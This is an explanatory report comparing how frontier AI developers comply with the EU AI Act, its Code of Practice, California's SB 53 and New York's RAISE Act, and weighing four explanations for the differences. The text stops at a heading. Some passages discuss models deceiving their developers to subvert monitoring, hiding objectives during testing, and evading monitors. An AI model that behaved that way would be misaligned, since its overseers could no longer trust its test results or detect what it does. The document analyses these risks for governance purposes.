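# Why frontier AI developers comply differently with the same laws

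## The obligations these companies share

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. For some years they chose what to publish about their models' dangers, training data and failures, but two laws now limit that choice. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A third law, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

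The companies have met these duties in different ways. Some signed the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act and others refused, and their risk thresholds, data summaries and incident reports also differ. Some of this variation exists because the companies do not all have the same duties. California, for example, does not require a safety framework (a published document on how a company judges whether a model is too dangerous, and what it does if so) from a developer with $300 million in yearly revenue and no larger affiliates, so the lack of one is not evidence of that developer's attitude to the law. Two companies comply differently only if the same duty applies to both and they meet it in different ways. Comparing them therefore requires checking the thresholds and dates that determine which duties apply to each.

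### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products, bind any developer that places such a model on the EU market. They apply wherever the company is based, as a European Commission question-and-answer page explains, and there is no minimum revenue. Even without a public launch, the rules cover models in internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

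A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have these obligations. It may count as a developer itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). This threshold comes from European Commission guidelines. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes them as non-binding, but says the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

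Every developer in scope has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
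- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the last of these duties requires developers to publish a document. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

Models that pose systemic risk fall into the second tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and belong in the tier. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can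 also designate other models on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models in the tier.

*Article 55* of the Act, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, sets out the tier's four additional obligations. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not require the company to publish anything.

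Compliance deadlines also depend on when a model was released. According to the European Commission, the duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. So in December 2026, a developer that has not published a training-data summary for a model from the spring of 2025 is not yet in breach.

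### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 of the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity in a single clause, without explaining what that involves. The Commission asked independent experts to work out the details, and they wrote the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show compliance with the Act if they sign and follow it. A developer that doesn't sign, or signs only part as xAI did, has the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way.

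The Code has three chapters. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the first, which turns the documentation duties into a form. Each item on the form is labelled with its intended reader. The AI Office sees its items only after making a request that gives a legal basis and a purpose. Companies building on the model can ask for more information and should get it within 14 days. The only information signatories must publish is contact information for requests, though the chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation. The Copyright chapter offers practical measures that a company can adopt for its copyright policy.

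Safety and Security, the longest chapter, covers only models with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter centers on two documents.

One shared obligation is a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. The company also describes the mitigations each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

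The other document, the Model Report, applies the framework to a particular model. It contains the company's detailed case for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that case would fail. It also contains the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The AI Office receives both without redactions, except any that national security law requires in the Model Report. The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A signatory could therefore comply fully while giving the AI Office several hundred pages and publishing very little, so comparing companies by what they post on their websites can mislead.

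### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's law, by contrast, centers on publication. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full statute in a database of AI laws, defines two classes of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large.

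Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need to include only seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card, the report on tests and safeguards that developers already publish with new models, is enough if it includes this information.

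Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework (the statute calls it a "frontier AI framework"). It has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. mitigations;
4. review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use;
5. third-party assessment;
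6. updates to the framework;
7. security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
8. critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance;
10. risks from the company's own use of its models.

The statute does not prescribe the answers a company gives in its framework, but the company breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

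Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public; a California legislative committee's analysis lists the change to confidential summaries among the amendments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and those reports are likewise exempt from public-records requests. The Office's first annual summary of the reports, anonymised and aggregated, is due from 1 January 2027. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

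SB 53 also covers a narrower set of dangers than the Code. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This list omits manipulation and, on the face of the text, cyberattacks in which a human hacker directs the model throughout, which the Code's cyber category clearly includes. A framework written for California can therefore leave out both and still cover every risk SB 53 requires.

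New York's law deliberately resembles California's SB 53 closely. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments of 27 March 2026 aligned the act with SB 53. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and ten framework topics as SB 53. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

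The differences are mostly in the direction of more supervision:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, where California has only "describes".
- A company that wants its own schedule for internal-use summaries needs the regulator's agreement.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
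- The incident deadline is shorter.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of these provisions a marked departure from California's approach. None of this binds anyone before 1 January 2027, so differences between companies in 2025 or 2026 don't count as divergence under New York law.

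### Which models are over the line

California's threshold is ten times the European one, so a model can be classed as a systemic risk under EU law without counting as a frontier model in California. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was trained with about 5×10^25 operations. The developer of a new model trained with that much compute would have to notify the EU's AI Office but would not owe a transparency report under California law.

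Developers rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. This is the best available count, but it extrapolates from a trend and covers only publicly announced, notable models.

Estimates for individual models vary in quality. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5×10^26, which would still be above the threshold if the estimate were three times too high. Epoch's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, but it labels this figure "Speculative" and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which includes the threshold. The writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 in *Frontier training compute* and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain.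 SB 53 complicates the estimates further by counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

The largest companies' flagship models of late 2026 probably exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from the bottom of the Opus 4 range would pass 10^26 in roughly five months. It is less certain whether mid-sized models, or those of companies some way behind the leaders, exceed the threshold, so little can be inferred when a document required by California is missing for them. The threshold may also change, because from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

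### How much each duty leaves to the company

These duties differ in how much they leave to the company, and that affects how much a difference between two companies can prove.

The training-data summary leaves developers little discretion. They all answer the same questions from the AI Office's template, so a reader can compare two summaries and see where one company was vague. How much detail counts as "sufficiently detailed" remains open. The seven basic facts in SB 53's transparency report leave even less discretion, since there are few ways to state a fact such as a release date.

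Safety frameworks leave companies much more discretion. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, and the company decides what to say about them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set any itself, so two companies can set quite different thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply. Omitting a topic is an obvious violation, but a weak answer may be lawful. Signatories of the Code have somewhat less freedom than companies subject only to SB 53, because the Code requires measurable tiers and names the four risks. Companies have similar discretion over the risk summaries in their transparency reports.

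Incident reporting leaves companies the most discretion, because a company must first decide whether it has a duty to report. Under SB 53, for instance, a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring counts as a reportable incident only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The company's own employees are best placed to judge whether a case meets these conditions, and if they decide against reporting, outsiders can't tell whether anything happened.

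Some duties are specific about what a document must contain but vague about when it is required. The contents of a transparency report are mostly settled, but the company judges whether an updated model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new report. It also judges whether an edit to its framework is "material". A signatory of the Code decides, at least in the first instance, whether publishing a summary is "necessary". If a document is missing altogether, the company may have decided that it wasn't required.

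The less discretion a legal duty leaves companies, the more a difference in how they comply needs explaining. Two companies with different frameworks may only have made different lawful choices, but different answers to the same question on a form are harder to justify.

### One release, two jurisdictions

An imaginary developer in California had $2 billion in revenue last year, has no earlier frontier model, and has signed all three chapters of the Code. On 2 March 2026 it commits to a training run of 3×10^26 operations and starts it the same day. It releases the finished model, with closed weights, in the EU and California on 1 October 2026.

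| Document | Who receives it | When | Source of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework, Californian version | The public | From 2 March, on a plain reading | SB 53 |
| Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | European Commission | By 16 March | AI Act, Article 52 |
| Safety framework, EU version | AI Office, unredacted | Final by 13 April at the latest, sent within five business days | Code |
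| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | SB 53 |
| Training-data summary | The public | By 1 October | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Copyright policy | No filing required | In place by 1 October | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Ready by 1 October | AI Act, Article 53; Code |
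| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | From 1 October; further requests within 14 days | AI Act, Article 53; Code |
| Model Report | AI Office | By 1 October | Code |
| Public summaries of the EU framework and Model Report | The public | Only if necessary; no date | Code |
| Transparency report, usually inside the system card | The public | By 1 October | SB 53 |
| Californian training-data documentation | The public | By 1 October | A separate state law |

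The first row has an early date because SB 53 applies once a company has begun training a frontier model and gives no grace period. The last row comes from an older Californian law on generative AI, mentioned in the bill digest carried by CalMatters. The AI Office's template for the European summary has no force under that law, though the two requirements are easy to confuse. One framework can serve both jurisdictions if it includes the contents each requires. The company can submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late, here by 22 October, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

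The company has more obligations after the release. If the model is still in use in New York on 1 January 2027, the company must have a disclosure statement on file there. By 1 April 2027, it must give the AI Office an updated Model Report, unless the model is unchanged or another of the Code's exceptions applies. The company would have to report a serious incident to both Brussels and Sacramento, under different definitions and deadlines.

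If the company had refused to sign the Code, every row based on the AI Act or Californian law would still apply. The company would no longer have to produce the EU framework, the Model Report or their public summaries, or meet their deadlines. Instead, it would have to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets a format or date for this. The company would still have to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and secure the weights. Judging whether it did those things better or worse than a signatory would depend largely on what it sent the Commission, which the Act keeps confidential.

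## Four explanations for unequal compliance

Commentators give four main reasons why developers comply differently with the same duty. The law may be vague enough that honest readers disagree about what it requires. Companies may disclose and promise only what won't put them at much of a disadvantage to their rivals. Some may lack the staff and money to do the work. The tests needed to comply may also not exist yet.

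The four explanations can all be true at once, and any of them could produce much the same thin safety framework. But they differ in which companies they predict will do badly, and on which duties. They also have to explain differences between companies. If every developer answers a question equally vaguely, something may be wrong with the law or the science, but there is no difference in compliance to explain.

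### Interpretation: the company sets the standard

A regulator can prescribe a method, such as a particular chimney filter, or set a result, such as an emissions limit, and let companies choose the method. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described another option, in which the regulator requires each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow the plan. Under rules of this kind, food processors identify the points where contamination could enter and set controls for each. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and the regulator can't easily measure the result it wants.

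Frontier AI meets both conditions, since nobody can measure how well a company has prevented a catastrophe that hasn't happened. SB 53's requirement that developers write a safety framework is almost purely management-based regulation, so legislators intended some of the differences in how companies comply. The drawback is that a regulator who didn't know enough to write a rule may not know enough to judge a plan either.

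Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy staff member, defends this design in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he argues that nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are, and that officials who tried to write detailed standards now would probably make safety practices worse. He also argues that progress in AI will change which standards are feasible and desirable. In *What Should Be Done*, from June 2026, he adds that the leading labs are currently best placed to write good frameworks and that only real-world experience will improve them. Ball discloses in that essay that OpenAI is his future employer and says the views are his own. The same reasoning supports other proposals for private oversight. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes it as the view that legislators and agencies understand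 these systems less well than the labs that build them.

Under SB 53, both the statute and the company's own framework can be ambiguous. As Ball points out, OpenAI's policy didn't change when SB 53 took effect, but following that policy became a legal duty. Within a day of OpenAI's first model release under the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of a violation. The dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's policy, and there was no trusted institution to settle it.

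There is some evidence of real confusion about the law, but it is mixed with evidence of commercial interest. Seven weeks before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) reported that companies were still working out which policies they had to disclose and which changes they had to flag. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported the same day that they were also asking how to protect their trade secrets.

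For comparing companies, the main objection to Ball's position is that it lets them pass off value judgments as technical ones. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes this argument about the Code of Practice, which sets the stages at which a company must disclose information but mostly lets the company decide what is relevant. One of her examples is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a capability test may be unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as if the model could have helped. Martino Lena calls this choice defensible, and OpenAI partly disclosed it. But it depends on a judgment about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, and the card doesn't distinguish that judgment from a technical decision.

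OpenAI's choice was cautious, since counting refusals as successes can only raise the measured capability. Unmarked value judgments don't have to favor the company. But an outsider comparing two system cards can't tell which differences reflect disagreement about facts and which reflect different tolerance for risk. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps that require such judgments, and that each company record what it decided at each step and why. The Office could then see which companies are consistent outliers.

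If honest differences in interpretation are the main cause of divergence, companies should differ a lot in their safety frameworks and little where the requirements are specific, as in the AI Office's template for training-data summaries. Each company should also be stricter than its rivals on some points and laxer on others, and the differences should shrink when a regulator publishes guidance.

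Differences in compliance might also shrink without guidance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague civil-rights statutes by setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel professionals promoted these as legal requirements, and judges came to treat having them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organizations a law regulates end up defining much of what it means.

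In frontier AI, part of this happened before the statutes passed. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026. Edelman's theory implies that companies' documents will grow more alike as their lawyers copy one another, and that regulators will come to accept the usual document as compliance, but not that the documents will be any good. Ball hopes that a few years of independent verification would lead companies to converge on best practice. The Midas Project expects them to converge on the weakest rules.

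### Commercial strategy: disclosing where it is cheap

The Midas Project's explanation starts with competition. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a company that pauses or slows down loses ground to rivals that don't, and that the pressure to weaken its commitments grows with the money at stake. The company also writes its own safety rules and judges whether it has kept them. Under these conditions, commitments can be weak even if nobody involved is negligent.

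Gallagher draws on a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted that companies would discard responsible scaling policies (Anthropic's term for a safety framework) once they became inconvenient. They argued that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing providers who supply it won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. So even a company that starts out motivated by safety has to act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described such pressure from the inside.

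The penalties do little to offset a low chance of being caught. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If a developer expects the state to catch one violation in ten, its expected fine is at most $100,000 per violation. A company at the law's annual revenue threshold of $500 million takes in that much in under two hours. Damage to its reputation could cost far more, but only if someone notices the violation.

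Disclosures about training data are the most likely to harm a developer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company which fully describes its data may give evidence to copyright holders who want to sue. Under AB 2013, California's older training-data law, penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, and a developer may rationally prefer that penalty to a large copyright claim. The AI Act makes this choice less attractive, because its fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Shen and colleagues also expect disclosures that comply on paper but use categories as vague as "publicly available online content", or list thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter.

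All of these companies want to make money, so the profit motive alone can't explain why they comply differently. The strategic explanation also depends on differences in their positions. One developer may have used more contested data than another, sell to businesses that ask for safety documents, or have built its reputation on caution. If this explanation is right, each company will be vaguest where disclosure would hurt it most, and those areas will differ between companies.

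Commercial interest can also favor safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which businesses that use an AI model bear costs when it makes errors. The developer can charge them more for a safer model, so profit alone leads it to invest in safety, and competition among its customers generally increases that investment. The analysis covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack wouldn't be the developer's customers, so a company following its commercial interest is likely to work carefully on reliability and do less about the severe risks that SB 53 and the Code address.

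Leicht and Hermle doubted that self-written policies could hold up on their own, but their argument is not necessarily against markets. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with Ball's overall vision of letting market forces shape the guardrails around AI, though he discusses its limits for the most transformative systems.

The strategic explanation is weak because it can fit any behavior, with limited disclosure read as self-protection and extensive disclosure as advertising. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the bill was before the legislature, which could reflect conviction or an attempt to impose on rivals costs that Anthropic already bore. To test the explanation, researchers would have to specify in advance which disclosures would hurt which company.

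A company can also publish a good document and ignore it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this decoupling in their classic 1977 account. They argued that organizations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them, and that the rules often get in the way of the work. So the organization keeps the rules on display, lets the work proceed separately, and avoids close inspection that would reveal the gap. Decoupling doesn't require a plan to deceive, and staff may sincerely believe in both the rules and the work.

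Decoupling is easy under SB 53, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But large developers are legally bound by their frameworks, so they also have a reason to promise less in them. Gallagher thinks this is why Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework for the Californian law. If she is right, enforcement narrows the gap between what developers promise and what they do partly by leading them to promise less.

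This is also where she and Ball disagree most. Both want independent verification, and Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. But she argues that an auditor who checks a company against a hollow framework will only confirm that the company complied with it. Ball calls this a legitimate criticism but replies that nobody else can yet write better standards and that there isn't much time. Gallagher would give the job to an expert body outside the companies, as in American accounting, where a private nonprofit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees it.

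### Cost: who can afford to comply

Much of the work these laws require costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, computing time and weeks of work, whatever the company earns. For example, a testing and compliance team of twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

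Few people who raise the cost argument attach figures to it. Shen and colleagues warn against overburdening small companies without changing what larger ones do. Ball fears that the expense and organizational complexity of outside verification could keep new companies out of the field. His one figure comes from accounting, where audit fees average under 0.10 percent of a public company's revenue. He got it by having an AI model analyze securities filings, and used a web search as a sanity check. At the $500 million threshold, that rate would come to less than $500,000 a year. But he uses the figure to show how cheaply a mature profession can provide trust, and frontier AI doesn't have such a profession yet.

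California's legislature accounted for the cost of compliance by including a revenue threshold in SB 53. The AI Act has no revenue threshold, although a company that can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations has substantial funds.

The cost argument is weak for the largest developers. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law that the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things". If that is right, the law added little work for them, and something other than cost explains any gaps in what they publish. Cost would still be a plausible explanation for a developer that trained a frontier model quickly without first building a safety team.

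If cost is the main cause of unequal compliance, companies with more revenue should comply better, and each company should improve as it grows. The gaps should be in expensive items such as evaluations and full risk reports. A release date or a contact address costs almost nothing to publish, so cost can't plausibly explain why a company leaves one out. Disclosures from companies with little money should also be late or brief more often than evasive.

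Delay also costs money, but it costs the most for the company that expects the most revenue from a release. A developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, as Ball explains in criticizing the US government's limits on model releases, so each week of waiting is expensive. A rich company that skips or shortens an evaluation to avoid this delay is making a commercial choice, and its behavior shouldn't count as evidence for the cost explanation.

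### Technical capacity: tests that can't support the claims

A developer may be willing to comply, understand the law and have plenty of money, and still be unable to show that its model is safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. Most current testing is behavioral, meaning that evaluators give the model tasks and look at what it does. This works well for showing that a model has a capability, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. However many tests are run, a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one.

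Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access to a model that each law's evidence implicitly depends on and the access independent evaluators routinely get. They rank access on a scale that runs from the model's behavior alone, through documentation and partial access to its internals, to full access and finally to evaluators embedded with state backing. They judge that evaluators could close the gap for Article 55 of the AI Act if developers gave them structured access, but that the tools and access now in wide use can't close it for SB 53.

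Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on judgment. Their rating for SB 53 depends on reading a lot into the statute, which doesn't require a company's summaries to prove that the model has no hidden objectives. They also separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. A company can therefore comply fully by making a claim that no outsider can check, so their argument is more about what compliance is worth than about why companies comply differently.

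Methods for examining a model's internals may eventually help. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Such methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators usually don't have. Seth and Sankarapu also don't think the methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

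Other work supports the general point. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identified six measurement problems in companies' frameworks before either law's duties applied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best third-party assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

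Training data is different because the technical limits mainly affect outsiders trying to check a company's answers. As Shen and colleagues explain, an outsider with access only to the model can't verify most of what a company says about its data. A model can memorize a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the book doesn't show that the developer left it out. Querying the model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. But the developer has the dataset, so it has little excuse for a vague answer. It may struggle to say whether the dataset contains a particular paragraph, because so much web text is duplicated, but it should know which large collections it used and whether it bought a license.

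The limits of the science are also the same for every developer, so alone they should make companies *similarly* weak on the same topics, such as loss of control. They can produce differences only if some companies have better testing teams or methods, and those differences should shrink once a good method becomes public. A company held back by the science also has no reason to hide it, so it should disclose what it couldn't test. If it instead drew confident conclusions from weak tests, commercial strategy would be a better explanation.

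In practice the two are hard to separate. Gallagher reports that OpenAI read one of its safeguards as applying only to models with long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it can't robustly evaluate. The lack of a test is a real technical problem, but OpenAI chose to let the safeguard wait for one. Seth and Sankarapu argue that pressure to deploy quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests favor behavioral evidence over deeper verification. If so, commercial pressure is one reason better tests don't exist yet.

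The developer's compliance staff may also not know what its engineers know. Diane Vaughan developed this idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's rocket boosters after earlier flights and had repeatedly judged it acceptable. As the information moved up through reviews and summaries, it lost the detail that made it alarming, and the outside bodies responsible for safety relied on NASA for their information. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's divisions and procedures keep people from knowing things, even when nobody hides anything.

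A researcher at an AI company may see a model evade monitoring and log it as a bug, and the lawyer who decides what to report to California may never hear of it. Structural secrecy predicts such failures mainly in incident reporting, where information has to pass through many people, and mainly in large companies with many divisions. It also predicts that the omissions will be haphazard and include facts that would have made the company look good. The cost explanation instead predicts that large companies will comply best.

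### Telling the explanations apart

Companies' stated motives are weak evidence of their actual ones. Meta's objection that the Code created legal uncertainty, for instance, could be a sincere reading of the law or a convenient one. Comparing how companies respond to different duties is more informative, because the duties differ in how much discretion they allow, how much compliance costs and how much an honest answer could harm the company.

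The training-data summary is probably the best test of the four explanations because it has a fixed form. The developer knows the main facts, and filling in the form costs little compared with training the model. Large differences between summaries would be hard to explain by interpretation, cost or technical capacity, even allowing for honest disagreement about how much detail is enough. If the companies with the most legal exposure also gave the vaguest answers, that would be good evidence for commercial strategy. Safety frameworks are a much weaker test, since they would be expected to differ under any of the four explanations.

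A fixed form makes answers comparable without ensuring that they are accurate. American food labels have a standard format and report quantities that a laboratory can measure. Yet when the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, the labels on 48 percent of them misstated vitamin A and C content, according to research that Shen and colleagues cite. Two companies could therefore submit equally detailed summaries, only one of them accurate, and someone comparing the documents would rate them equally.

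The table sets out what each explanation predicts, with separate rows for the theories whose predictions differ from those of the explanation they refine.

| Explanation | Where differences should be largest | Who should do worst | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretation | Duties with open wording, such as safety frameworks; small on fixed forms | No consistent group | Large differences on a fixed form, or readings that nearly always favor the company |
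| Legal endogeneity (Edelman) | Soon after a law takes effect, then shrinking | Newcomers that haven't adopted the usual documents | Differences that last for years, or regulators that reject common industry practice |
| Commercial strategy | Items whose disclosure invites lawsuits, helps rivals or delays a release | Whoever has most to lose from that disclosure | Companies volunteering damaging facts while their rivals stay silent |
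| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Between a company's documents and its conduct | Companies that face the least inspection | Conduct that matches the documents when outsiders check |
| Cost | Labor-intensive work, such as evaluations and Model Reports | Developers with the least revenue | Rich developers leaving out cheap items, or poorer ones doing better |
| Technical capacity | Topics without reliable tests, such as loss of control | Developers with the weakest testing teams | Large differences on facts that every developer knows about itself |
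| Structural secrecy (Vaughan) | Incident reports | Large companies with many divisions | Omissions that consistently favor the company |

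## Signing, partly signing or refusing the EU Code of Practice

In July 2025 the largest AI developers had to decide whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and several explained their decisions publicly. Their statements about the law were a poor guide to what they later did under it. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed one of the Code's three chapters, yet both have published training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. Mistral signed the whole Code but came last in a July 2026 safety ranking.

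### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code. Seven are large or well-known developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. No later signature or withdrawal seems to have been reported by early December.

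The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on the list. Meta announced that it would not sign and gave reasons. The Chinese companies' absence is weaker evidence of refusal, because the Code has no signing deadline and companies don't have to explain why they haven't signed.

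Signing the code also commits some companies to much more work than others, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to a European Commission FAQ, companies without such a model may sign that chapter voluntarily and should then specify which of their models it will cover.

xAI declined the Code's Copyright chapter, which contains the commitments to respect opt-outs from text and data mining (automated copying of works for analysis, including AI training). In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), xAI answers "No" when asked whether it has signed a Code that includes those commitments. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that the summary says xAI has not signed the Code, which would contradict the Commission's list. Because the question covers only a Code with those commitments,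 xAI's answer and the Commission's list are both correct.

### What signing changes in law

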